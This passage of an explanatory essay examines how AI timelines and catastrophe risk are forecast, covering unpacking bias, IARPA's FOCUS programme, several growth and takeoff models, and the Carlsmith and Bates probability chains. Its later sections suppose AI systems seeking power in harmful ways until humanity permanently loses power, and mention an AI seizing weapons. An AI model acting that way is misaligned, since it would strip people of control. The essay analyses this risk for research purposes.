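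Psychologists call this the unpacking effect. People give a possibility a higher total probability when someone describes it in parts. The effect also appears outside history. In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students how likely it was that a random death in the United States was from natural causes. The students put the chance at 58%, but when the question listed heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, splitting the question into accidents, homicides and other unnatural causes raised the total from 32% to 53%.

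The true figures were 92% for natural causes and 8% for unnatural ones, so unpacking made the first answer more accurate and the second less accurate. A detailed list can remind people of things they had forgotten, or it can make unlikely things vivid, and you can't tell from the rise in the total which has happened. We can check the students' answers against death certificates, but we have no such record for checking judgements about wars that could have started in 1962 and didn't.

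Considering detailed alternatives helps counter hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it has happened. But Tetlock's later book, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), found that it can also distort probability estimates. In exercises about possible futures, open-minded experts, who drew on many ideas, inflated the probabilities of detailed scenarios more than experts who relied on one big theory and tended to dismiss scenarios that didn't fit it. The open-minded experts had been more accurate in ordinary forecasting.

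### Ten ways to fail and ten ways to be saved

Suppose two forecasters both start out thinking that the transition has a 30% chance of ending badly and a 70% chance of ending well.

The first lists ten ways it could end badly, such as an AI system seizing weapons, an engineered pandemic, or governments gradually handing over decisions they can't take back. The forecaster sorts the bad endings by which disaster comes first, so that no ending counts twice. Each of the ten seems unlikely but not absurd, so the forecaster gives each 5%, for a total of 50%. If the forecaster replaces the original figure with this total, the estimate rises from 30% to 50% without any new information about AI.

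The second forecaster lists ten ways a disaster could be avoided. For instance, the company might find the fault in testing, a government might shut down a data centre, or the technical problem might turn out to be easy. The forecaster gives each a 9% chance of being the main reason things go well. These add up to 90%, which leaves 10% for a disaster.

| | Bad endings | Good endings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
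| Both forecasters at the start | 30% | 70% | 100% |
| After listing ten bad endings | 50% | 70% | 120% |
| After listing ten good endings | 30% | 90% | 120% |

The two forecasters could now argue about whether the risk is 50% or 10%, even though they began with the same opinion and differ only in which side they described in detail. People who worry about AI presumably spend more time thinking of disasters, and people who build it spend more time thinking of fixes, so some real disagreements may partly arise in the same way.

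Adding the probabilities of the first forecaster's ten disasters also over-counts if more than one can happen in the same world. If ten events each have a 5% chance, the chance that at least one happens is between 5% and 50%, depending on how much they overlap. If they are independent, it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The ten probabilities are therefore not enough to calculate the chance of at least one disaster, even if every one of them is right.

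The direction of the error also depends on how the forecaster combines the parts. Adding up many separate routes tends to raise an estimate, while multiplying many required steps along one route tends to lower it, as Carlsmith worried. Step-by-step estimates of AI risk face the second problem.

### The FOCUS programme

Experts' claims about alternative histories have mostly not been tested, because nobody can rerun history with one event changed. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, saw this as a practical problem. When analysts miss something important, a review may conclude that they would have got it right if they had checked their assumptions. This counterfactual claim can become standard advice without anyone testing it. IARPA's *Proposers Day Notification for Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings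 (FOCUS)* (2017) noted that little research had measured how accurate such claims are, or whether the lessons people draw from them are usually right.

IARPA's FOCUS programme evaluated methods for reasoning about what might have happened in history. Intelligence Community News' *IARPA posts draft FOCUS BAA* gives July 2018 as the planned start. The programme concentrated on methods that lead individuals and teams through a fixed series of considerations. Because history can't be rerun, IARPA evaluated the methods by having hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations.

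Forecasters' judgements of how events could have gone can be checked in a strategy game, because the organisers can save a game halfway through, change one thing, such as which city a player attacked, and play on from there. Forecasters who have studied the original game say what they think happened in the changed one, and the organisers compare the answers with the result. If the game involves chance, the organisers can play the changed version 100 times and compare the answers with how often each outcome occurred.

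The changed game also separates causes from coincidences. Players with large armies might lose more often than others because players under attack build armies. Giving a player an extra army and playing on would show that armies don't cause defeat, though someone who had only watched finished games could easily conclude that they do.

According to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, Tetlock, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and some superforecasters formed a second Good Judgment Project to compete in the tournament. One participant recalls rounds based on *Civilization V*, in which players build rival civilisations over thousands of years, and on Recon Chess, a version of chess in which players can't see their opponent's pieces and must scout for them.

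The public results are limited. IARPA credits FOCUS with improving analysts' ability to learn from the past and to work out how history would have differed if someone had acted differently, but gives no accuracy figures. An older programme page, IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, refers readers to Google Scholar for publications. No published overall evaluation appears to compare the methods or report how often people were right.

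In a counterfactual forecasting competition with simulated games, members of small teams followed a structured process and each made several estimates. Combining all of each member's estimates gave better team answers than the other methods, including taking one estimate per person and giving more weight to people who had performed well before. This comparison doesn't establish how good the answers were.

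Even excellent results in *Civilization V* would not have shown that forecasters can judge how history could have gone. The game has fixed rules, which a forecaster can learn by playing it enough. An expert on the missile crisis has to guess how Khrushchev would have responded to an air strike, and gets no feedback on that guess, however much they study. Skill at forecasting the game could come from general habits of careful reasoning, which might carry over to history and AI, or from knowing the game, which wouldn't.

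### Asking both questions

Some of the inconsistency is easy to find without a simulation. Researchers can ask half of a survey's respondents for the chance that people keep control of AI until 2100 and the other half for the chance that they lose it. Asking one person both questions in a row works less well, because most people will subtract their first answer from 100. Suppose the first group's average is 85% and the second's is 25%, which add up to 110%. The risk of losing control is then 15% based on the first question and 25% based on the second. Researchers should report both figures, since the gap between them comes from the wording.

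It is also worth making the probabilities add up to 1, but the usual method of dividing each by the total doesn't undo the effect of unpacking. The forecaster who listed ten bad endings would divide 50 by 120 and get a risk of about 42%. The one who listed ten good endings would divide 30 by 120 and get 25%. Each set of probabilities would then add up to 1, but the forecasters would still disagree, even though both started from a risk of 30%.

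It seems better to describe both sides in equal detail before correcting the total. In the example, ten bad endings at 5% and ten good ones at 9% add up to 140%, so the corrected risk is 50/140, or about 36%. Both forecasters would now get the same figure if they combined their lists, though it could still be wrong. The result also depends on how the forecaster divides up the endings, because someone who split the bad ones into twenty would probably get a higher figure.

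Independent opinions can help when the answer to a question will never be known. Reciprocal scoring rewards panels of accurate forecasters for predicting what other such panels will say. In a randomised experiment, it produced forecasts about as accurate as those from ordinary scoring. Researchers then used it to estimate how 13 US government policies affected the Covid-19 pandemic. On questions about AI, however, two panels that have read the same vivid scenarios may predict each other very well and both be wrong.

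### Predicting the past

Checking experts against known answers is the stronger test, and historians could do it more often than they do. In *Predicting the Past*, Gill, Trachtenberg, Tetlock and colleagues (2025) propose that historians make retrodictions, which are predictions about past events made before seeing the evidence. For example, at least one historian had concluded that Britain's First World War debts to the United States effectively stopped mattering in 1940. Later archival work found that they continued to cause diplomatic tension for decades.

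Historians could publish retrodictions at the end of an article, or register them before visiting an archive. They could also check the guesses in old books against files that have since opened. The most ambitious proposal is a retrodiction tournament. The organisers would collect recently released documents that participants hadn't seen and describe the background to each one. Participants would predict what the documents contain, state their confidence and explain their reasoning. With enough questions, the organisers could find out whether claims that a historian calls 80% likely are true about 80% of the time, and which ways of reasoning work best.

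Gill and colleagues report no tournament results, so we don't know how well historians would do. Research on forecasting gives reason for caution. In tournaments that Tetlock ran in the 1980s and 1990s, which collected nearly 30,000 forecasts, experts who relied on one big idea did no better than random guessing, and more flexible experts did only modestly better. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes how a later project beat the simple average of the crowd, partly by training forecasters to avoid common biases, so at least some improvement is possible.

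Researchers already run a version of this test on AI systems. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues) gives AI forecasters 1,417 questions about past events and a fixed collection of 15 million documents to search. Researchers can score the forecasts immediately because the outcomes are already known.

A historian who is very good at retrodiction, or inferring what did happen, could still be poor at judging counterfactuals. Counterfactual judgements can be tested in simulated worlds, and *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) scores AI models' predictions about changed versions of a strategy game. But new facts about the past can also change what experts should think nearly happened. In 1992, former Soviet officials disclosed that Soviet forces in Cuba had possessed short-range nuclear weapons during the missile crisis, for use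 against an invasion. American invasion planners had not known this for certain. An expert who had thought the weapons were unlikely to be there would have had good reason to raise the estimated chance that an invasion would have led to nuclear war.

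## Simulations of the speed of AI progress

Anyone who builds an equation model has to write down the rules behind their judgement, which experts who imagine history going differently rarely do. A computer can then apply those rules in thousands of runs. Most equation models of the transition cover only its speed. They estimate dates for stages such as the automation of AI research, but not whether the transition goes well or badly for humanity. Speed still matters for rare outcomes, because people have less time to catch a mistake if AI goes from human level to far beyond it in months instead of decades.

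### World output as one draw from a random process

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, treats world economic output since 10,000 BC as one path drawn from a random growth process. Without the randomness, and slightly simplified, the process is

dY/dt = sY^(1+B),

where Y is world output, dY/dt is how fast it grows, and s and B are constants. If B is 0, output grows by the same percentage every year. If B is above 0, a larger economy grows by a larger percentage, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. With B = 0.5, an economy that needs 20 years for its next doubling needs about 14 for the one after and 10 for the one after that. Infinitely many doublings fit into about 68 years, at which point output becomes infinite.

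Roodman added random shocks throughout, estimated the constants and the typical size of the shocks from the historical record, and ran the process forward. Output became infinite in almost every run, with a median date of 2047. Infinite output is physically impossible, and income per person in the richest countries has grown fairly steadily for two centuries. Roodman took the result mainly as a sign that the world economy is unstable. Because of the shocks, two runs with identical inputs can end differently, unlike in the later models of AI progress.

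### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson, then also at Open Philanthropy, built a growth model that, unlike Roodman's equation, represents AI separately. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives its three core formulas, for the output of ordinary goods and services, of research on computer hardware and of research on AI software. Each takes in capital, labour and effective compute, the amount of computing adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. Part of the output goes back into chips and research, which increases effective compute. AI can then do more tasks, and the extra automation raises output again.

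Davidson's Monte Carlo simulation draws its inputs from ranges that reflect his own beliefs. One input is the computing needed to train AI that can do all cognitive work, with a median of about 10³⁶ operations using 2022 algorithms. Full automation of the economy arrived before 2100 in 89% of runs, and the median date was 2043. The median time from AI that could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them was 2.9 years. The time was 0.8 years or less in a tenth of runs and 12.5 years or more in another tenth.

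Takeoff was slow in 74% of runs. By the usual definition, proposed by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year. A slow transition can therefore still take only a few years. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* itself gives medians of 2045 and 3.6 years, so the main figures for a single model vary a little between write-ups.

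### The AI 2027 model and its critic

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. They supported it with a simulation that estimated when a company would have a superhuman coder. This is roughly an AI that programs as well as the company's best engineers, works 30 times as fast and runs in many copies. The simpler of their two methods used time horizons, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes successfully 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person.

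Each forecaster chose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need, which for Lifland was about ten years of work. The computer started from a horizon of 15 minutes, drew a doubling time of around 4.5 months, and calculated when the horizon would reach the target. The forecasters gave about 40% weight each to a constant doubling time and to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling took 10% less time than the last. They then shortened the result to allow for AI speeding up the research.

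A computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique that June. The main target was the superexponential curve. On that curve, n doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months,

which never exceeds 45 months, however large n is. Going from 15 minutes to ten years of work takes about 16 doublings, or 37 months. A Reddit user had tried starting the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead. That adds about 36 doublings, but they take only eight months between them. An AI 60 billion times worse would thus become a superhuman coder less than a year later. The forecasters had also fixed the 10% figure instead of drawing it from a range, although few inputs mattered more.

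titotal then ran the model backwards. The formula for AI's help with research implied that progress in early 2025 was about two thirds faster than in 2022, while one of the forecasters had put the real speed-up at 3% to 30%. The time-horizon record had only 11 data points, and titotal fitted two different accelerating curves to them about equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. As for the second and more elaborate method, the write-up described a curve fitted to scores on a benchmark of AI research tasks, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves.

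Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty, agreed to correct several mistakes, and said that most of the misleading passages came from a lack of polish. Lifland's revised version sampled the 10% figure from a range. Despite the faults, Lifland and Kokotajlo stood by their main conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They still considered the model the best available and challenged critics to build a better one. They also defended some form of acceleration, arguing that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon. titotal doubted this because a task that takes a person a thousand years still has a finite length.

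The critique by titotal was mostly right on the narrow points, and Lifland conceded that having so many free parameters is a reason to distrust the model. The critique weakened the conclusion less, because showing that a curve is arbitrary doesn't show that the date it predicts is wrong, and titotal didn't offer another date.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, published at the end of December 2025, replaces the same forecasters' earlier model. It divides progress towards superintelligence into three stages. The first ends with an Automated Coder, which can replace an AI company's whole coding staff. The second ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which also matches the best human researcher's research taste, meaning the judgement to pick good directions and experiments and to learn from the results. In the third stage, the intelligence explosion, AI improves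 itself without needing human researchers. This stage ends with artificial superintelligence, which the forecasters define as AI that exceeds the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The same equations run through all three stages. Let S be the efficiency of AI software and C the computing used for training, so that effective compute is E = C × S. Software improves according to

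dS/dt = S^(1−β) × T × X,

where T is research taste, X is the rate at which the company gets experiments done, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find. If S doubles while taste and experiments stay the same, its percentage growth rate falls by a factor of 2^β.

X depends on coding labour and computing power for experiments, and a shortage of either limits it. Both have diminishing returns. By default, a hundred times as much coding labour counts as only about ten times as much, because many coders working in parallel can't replace one working faster.

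The feedback loop closes through E. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of the coding, which raises X, and its research taste improves, which raises T. Both speed up the growth of S, and so of E. Late in the process, extra coding adds little because the company runs short of computing for experiments. Taste then matters most. Suppose taste doubles m times for each doubling of effective compute. With computing held fixed, the equation becomes

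dS/dt = kS^(1+m−β),

for some constant k. This is Roodman's equation with m − β in place of B. If taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the process runs away until it meets physical limits.

Each run draws a value for each uncertain input from the forecaster's range, solves the equations forward in time, and records when the AI reaches each milestone. Some inputs are correlated. For example, AI's research taste tends to improve quickly in runs where its coding ability does. The METR time-horizon trend sets the amount of effective compute that an Automated Coder needs. Other inputs have much less evidence behind them, and the AI Futures Project calls many of them intuitive guesses. The evidence on how research taste varies between people includes a survey with 12 responses.

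With Lifland's inputs, the median date for the Automated Coder was late 2030, and a tenth of runs had not reached it by 2062. Superintelligence followed within a year in 26% of runs and within three years in 43%. The distribution has a long tail of late dates partly because, as the AI Futures Project explained to a reader, the forecasters expect computing and staff to grow more slowly in later years. If AI misses the early dates, later progress is therefore slower too.

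Lifland and Kokotajlo both started from these frequencies and adjusted them to reach their own degrees of belief. Lifland moved the median to 2032 and the 90th percentile to 2085 to account for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. The model also leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips, so Lifland raised the chance of superintelligence within three years of the Automated Coder from 43% to 60%. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range at both ends.

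### How far the new structure moved the dates

With every input at its median, the old time-horizon model gave a superhuman coder in January 2027 on the superexponential curve and in September 2028 on the constant one. The new model gave December 2031. The forecasters broke down the five-year difference from the earlier date:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before the superhuman coder arrives | about 2 years |
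| Computing for experiments included as a limit on research | about 1 year |
| Slower growth in a company's computing and staff | about 1 year |
| New estimates of other inputs, mostly for the time-horizon trend | about 1 year |

The first two changes, which account for about three years, are to the model's structure. In the old model, software never got harder to improve, so an AI that doubled the speed of research would double the pace of progress forever. The forecasters say they hadn't noticed this assumption. They had also overestimated how much AI would help on the way to a superhuman coder, partly because of a bug. titotal had criticized the same part of the model, mainly because it fitted the past badly.

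Under the new model, there is only a 9% chance that a superhuman coder arrives by the old model's median date. Lifland had allowed for unknown mistakes in the old model by forecasting a superhuman coder in 2030, later than the simulation's output of December 2028. The later revision also delayed the date, but by about twice as much.

Three years probably underestimates the model error. The same people built both models and used the same time-horizon data, so comparing the models doesn't reveal any mistakes they share. The revision also doesn't prove that the later date is more accurate. Kokotajlo found that replacing the new model's superexponential curve with a constant doubling time, and changing nothing else, delayed the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. Time-horizon data can't yet show which curve is right.

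Takeoff also changed. In the old model, each doubling of the speed-up from AI took about 30% less time than the one before. In the new model's median case, with taste as the only source of improvement, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, so there is no runaway. Taste alone does produce a runaway in 38% of runs, and in 17% of runs the acceleration is at least as strong as in the old model.

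### Two updates in 2026

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, kept the model's structure and changed its inputs. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Because METR had revised its time horizons and new models had continued the fast trend that began in 2024, Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon an Automated Coder needs from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That last change rested on his judgement of what the measurements mean, without a new measurement of the requirement itself.

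The August update addressed the weakness that titotal had singled out. Forecasters disagreed about whether the time-horizon trend would accelerate, and nobody knew which horizon an Automated Coder needs, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. The AI Futures Project added two other ways to set the target. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which the forecasters prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

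A simple version of the uplift method uses three numbers. Kokotajlo thought that AI was making programmers twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that the uplift's excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. This date depends heavily on the starting uplift. If the uplift in August had been 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly the lowest plausible value, reaching 20 would take about 44 months.

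This version also avoids the flaw that titotal found by running the old model backwards. Uplift is now 1 plus an exponentially growing term, so it approaches 1, the speed of people working without AI, further back in time. A reader of titotal's critique had suggested nearly the same fix in 2025.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the inputs for each method. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing some of the inputs.

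The August version also simulates the training of each new leading model. In earlier versions, a better algorithm helped immediately, but in practice a company has to train a model with it first. This change made very fast takeoffs less common. Other revisions made them more common, because early results from a test of AI research taste led Lifland to assume faster improvement. Overall, the forecast dates were slightly earlier than in April. With the inputs of Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. As of late November, the AI Futures Project had not published a newer forecast.

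Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts still differ by some years, although they use the same equations. According to the AI Futures Project, one of the main differences outside the model is Kokotajlo's intuition, which Lifland doesn't share, that the progress of coding agents is leading to an Automated Coder in 2027 or 2028.

### METR's eight-parameter model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and Thomas Kwa of METR wanted to know whether a forecast needs so many. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026, describes a model with eight, which took Kwa about 15 hours to build and write up. It has two equations:

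dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × (log(CS) − log H))

S, C and β have nearly the same meanings as before. L is the number of human researchers, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. H is the effective compute at which f reaches one half, and v sets how quickly f rises with effective compute. σ is an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The exponents α and ζ measure how much labour and computing add to research.

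In this model, people do only the tasks that AI can't. If AI does half of all tasks, the same staff can put twice the effort into each of the rest, so human labour counts double. If AI does 99%, human labour counts a hundredfold. To be cautious, Kwa kept AI's share below 100% and left out superexponential time horizons and any separate research taste.

| Input | Range or assumption |
|---|---|
| Share of research automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
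| Growth in effective compute needed to go from 50% to 73% automation | 4.5 to 67 times |
| Labour's share of the research exponents, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Sum of the exponents, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Difficulty of further software improvement, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5 times a year |
| Human researchers | double yearly until 2029, then grow 10% a year |
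| Computing | grows 2.6 times a year until 2029, then gradually slows |

Kwa drew each uncertain input independently from a triangular distribution, in which the probability rises linearly from the lowest value to the most likely one, then falls linearly to the highest. The second row shows converted values for v, because Kwa drew 1/v, between 1.5 and 4.2. METR plots 40 of the resulting trajectories. Most reach 99% automation by the early to mid-2030s, with a median in 2032. By 2035, research output is typically 300 to 3,000 times its starting level.

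A hand calculation comes close to the median. With the middle value of each range, going from 37.5% to 99% automation takes about a two-million-fold increase in effective compute. In January 2026, software and computing together were multiplying effective compute by about 13 a year. At that pace, the increase would take 5.7 years, until autumn 2031. Feedback from automation speeds up progress, but slower growth in computing and harder problems roughly cancel this out.

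The feedback is mild because labour has a small exponent. With middle parameter values, going from 50% to 99% automation multiplies the human contribution by 50 but research output by only about 2.3. One year of growth in computing multiplies research output by about 1.9. In Kwa's sensitivity tests, labour's share likewise hardly affects the date, which depends most on β and on how readily extra capability turns into automation.

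### Comparing the two spreads

The medians are close. Kwa's is 2032 for 99% automation of AI research, while the AI Futures Model with Lifland's inputs had given late 2030 for the Automated Coder. Kwa concluded that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification. That seems fair as far as the simplifications go, but the smaller model is not an independent check on the larger one, because it is a simplified version of it and Kwa took many of the inputs from existing models and from asking around.

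The spreads differ much more. A tenth of Lifland's December runs went past 2062 without an Automated Coder, while most of Kwa's trajectories finish within a few years of each other. Much of the gap comes from how the two models represent uncertainty. With a triangular distribution, no run can draw a value outside the stated range. Independent draws also tend to offset each other, because a run with an extreme value for one input usually has average values for the rest. Kwa also removed the input that produced much of the large model's spread, which sets whether time horizons accelerate. By Kwa's account, that input alone could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

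Kwa removed it because time horizons are too poorly defined to fix its value and because direct estimates of uplift give tighter ranges. The August update from the AI Futures Project took the same approach. Still, a narrower spread in a simpler model is not evidence that anyone knows more about the date. For rare outcomes, the tails matter most, and here the modeller's choice of distribution largely determines them. With only 40 trajectories, an outcome with a 2% chance in the model would fail to appear about 45% of the time.

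Kwa wrote that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. Testing the model on earlier years is probably not possible, because it mainly describes the automation of research, and AI did very little of the research before 2025.

### Speed-ups measured inside Anthropic

Some direct evidence arrived in November 2026, after METR had spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR concluded Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers disagreed among themselves on some points, and Anthropic's redactions limited what they could publish.

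Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's estimate a wide interval, roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with AI probably responsible for most of the acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average.

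The estimates of twelvefold productivity and a doubled pace can both be right. In METR's February model, research output rises with labour to the power α, which is about 0.21 at the middle of the ranges. Multiplying effective labour by 12 then multiplies research output by about 1.7, or by 1.3 to 2.4 across the full ranges. METR's estimate is towards the upper end of that span. The comparison is rough because staff may overestimate their gains and part of any extra output goes into overcoming harder problems.

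The level of automation is harder to reconcile with the model. An uplift of 12 corresponds to AI doing about 92% of research tasks. Under the model's middle values, the share is 37.5% in January 2026 and reaches 92% only in about 2029. Either the staff estimates are far too high or automation at Anthropic is well ahead of the model. At least one careful forecaster's estimate was too low. Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

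A measurement from one company can help narrow the inputs, but it provides little evidence about the later stages. METR found no strong bottlenecks up to October 2026. In the AI Futures Model, the shortage of computing power for experiments slows research most after AI has taken over the coding, and no company had yet reached that point.

### Ignorance and luck in these runs

In Davidson's model, the AI Futures Model and METR's model, the computer draws the inputs at the start of a run and the equations determine everything else, so two runs with the same inputs give the same dates. The spread across runs therefore comes entirely from uncertainty about the parameters, as in the doomed-or-safe ensemble described earlier. The 38% of runs with a runaway in research taste reflect the forecasters' uncertainty about whether taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

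Among the December runs in which a superhuman coder arrived in 2027, 35% had a stronger acceleration than the old AI 2027 model, compared with 17% of all runs. If the model is right, an early arrival should roughly double a forecaster's probability of such a takeoff. But the forecasters wrote part of the link between early arrival and fast takeoff into the inputs themselves, and Kokotajlo has doubts about it. If the Automated Coder arrives late, companies will have far more computing power, which could make the takeoff extremely fast.

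Halstead has added two random adjustments by hand to allow roughly for model error, rather than to represent events that could go either way. The first makes the takeoff last at least six months in a randomly chosen quarter of runs, in case real research has delays that the equations omit. The second caps the length of each takeoff at two, five or ten years, or leaves it uncapped, with equal probability, because AI may speed up the production of chips.

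The simulations leave out almost all such events. No run contains a war over Taiwan, a stolen model, or an accident that leads a government to close a laboratory. In September 2026, according to NDTV, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. The equations have no term for whether the companies comply. Since August, the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, some of the forecasters assumed this condition, while the documentation implied the opposite.

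A modeller could add a political shock with a few more lines of code. Suppose each year brings a 5% chance of an event that stops frontier AI research for three years. About 26% of runs would then contain at least one such event within six years, and two runs with identical inputs could reach superintelligence three years apart. But the 5% would have to come from someone's judgement about politics, because it can't be derived from the equations for software and computing.

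## Simulations that give a probability of catastrophe

A timeline model can stop at the date when AI overtakes people. To estimate the probability of catastrophe, a modeller has to continue the simulation past that date, with rules for whether AI systems work against their developers and whether anyone can stop them. There is far less evidence for those rules than for the growth of computing power, so most of the inputs are opinions. Readers can easily mistake the result for a measurement.

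### Carlsmith's six steps

Most later models borrow the chain of steps in Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* The report is about AI systems that have advanced abilities, make plans, and understand what they could do with more power. The chain leads to a catastrophe by 2070 only if people can build such systems by then and have strong reasons to do so. It must also be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than systems that do but still look worth using. Some of the systems in use must then seek power in harmful ways, and their power-seeking must grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. Finally, that loss must amount to an existential catastrophe.

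In 2021 Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step given the earlier ones, and multiplied these probabilities to get about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%. The health economist Bates, who wrote *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* later that year, found no published account of which steps had changed. The model only multiplies the probabilities, so the increase reflects a change in Carlsmith's opinions about the steps or about the total.

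### Bates's survey and its 5,000 combinations

Bates entered the essay in a contest held by the Future Fund, a philanthropy that put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15% if people build artificial general intelligence (AGI). To get inputs, Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The survey assumed that people do build AGI and excluded disasters in which someone deliberately gives an AI a catastrophic task.

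| Step, given the steps before it | Carlsmith in 2021 | Average in Bates's survey |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such AI by 2070 | 65% | assumed |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 97.2% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | not a step | 62.5% |
| The AI gets into situations where it can do great damage | 65% | 85.1% |
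| Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 57.0% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 87.2% |
| Product | 5.1% | 18.7% |

The wording of some steps differed between the two, so the rows match only roughly.

Bates then replaced each average with the full set of answers. A spreadsheet picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, then multiplied the picks to make one synthetic forecast. It did this 5,000 times. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same method in 2018 to study why people see no sign of alien civilisations.

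A single low pick greatly reduces the result. Four picks of 60% followed by one of 10% give 1.3%, and later picks can't raise the product because none can exceed 100%. About half of the synthetic forecasts were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or higher. Bates gave their geometric mean, 1.6%, as the headline figure, but put more weight on the spread and concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

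That conclusion assumes that the spread of people's answers matches the spread of risks the world might have. The survey would have produced the same 5,000 forecasts if the true risk were 20% and many of the respondents were badly wrong. Bates accepts that the headline describes what a community believes and is only as good as that community's judgement.

### Mean, median and geometric mean

Suppose an ensemble has three runs, with risks of 0.1%, 3% and 42%. The mean is about 15% and the median is 3%. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three risks multiplied together, is 2.3%. If the lowest risk falls from 0.1% to 0.001%, the mean and median hardly change, but the geometric mean drops to 0.5%. The geometric mean therefore depends heavily on whether someone who thinks a step is nearly impossible writes 1% or 0.01%. Bates had to change answers of 0% to 1% for the calculation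 to work.

The median and mean of Bates's forecasts are similarly far apart. The median is just under 3%, and Bates puts the mean at perhaps 15%. The mean should be close to 18.7%, because the mean of a product of independent draws equals the product of their means.

The mean is the right figure to use for a decision. If the three runs describe equally likely worlds, we would expect about 45 catastrophes in 300 such worlds, or 15%. An insurer who priced policies at the 2.3% rate would go bankrupt. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, a write-up from the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project, makes this objection to Bates and explains why the same method worked for alien civilisations. Suppose the galaxy is equally likely to contain ten billion civilisations besides ours or none. The mean is five billion, but the chance of finding nobody is still 50%. That chance depends on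 how much of the distribution lies below one civilisation, so uncertainty can change it a great deal. The chance of an AI catastrophe, by contrast, is already an average over the possible risks.

The project's modellers showed this by starting from Carlsmith's 5% and adding more and more uncertainty to each of the six steps. The median fell to about 0.75%, while the mean barely moved. For any two steps with probabilities x and y,

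E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y),

where E is the mean and the covariance, cov(x, y), measures how far x and y rise and fall together. If they vary independently, the covariance is zero and uncertainty doesn't affect the mean.

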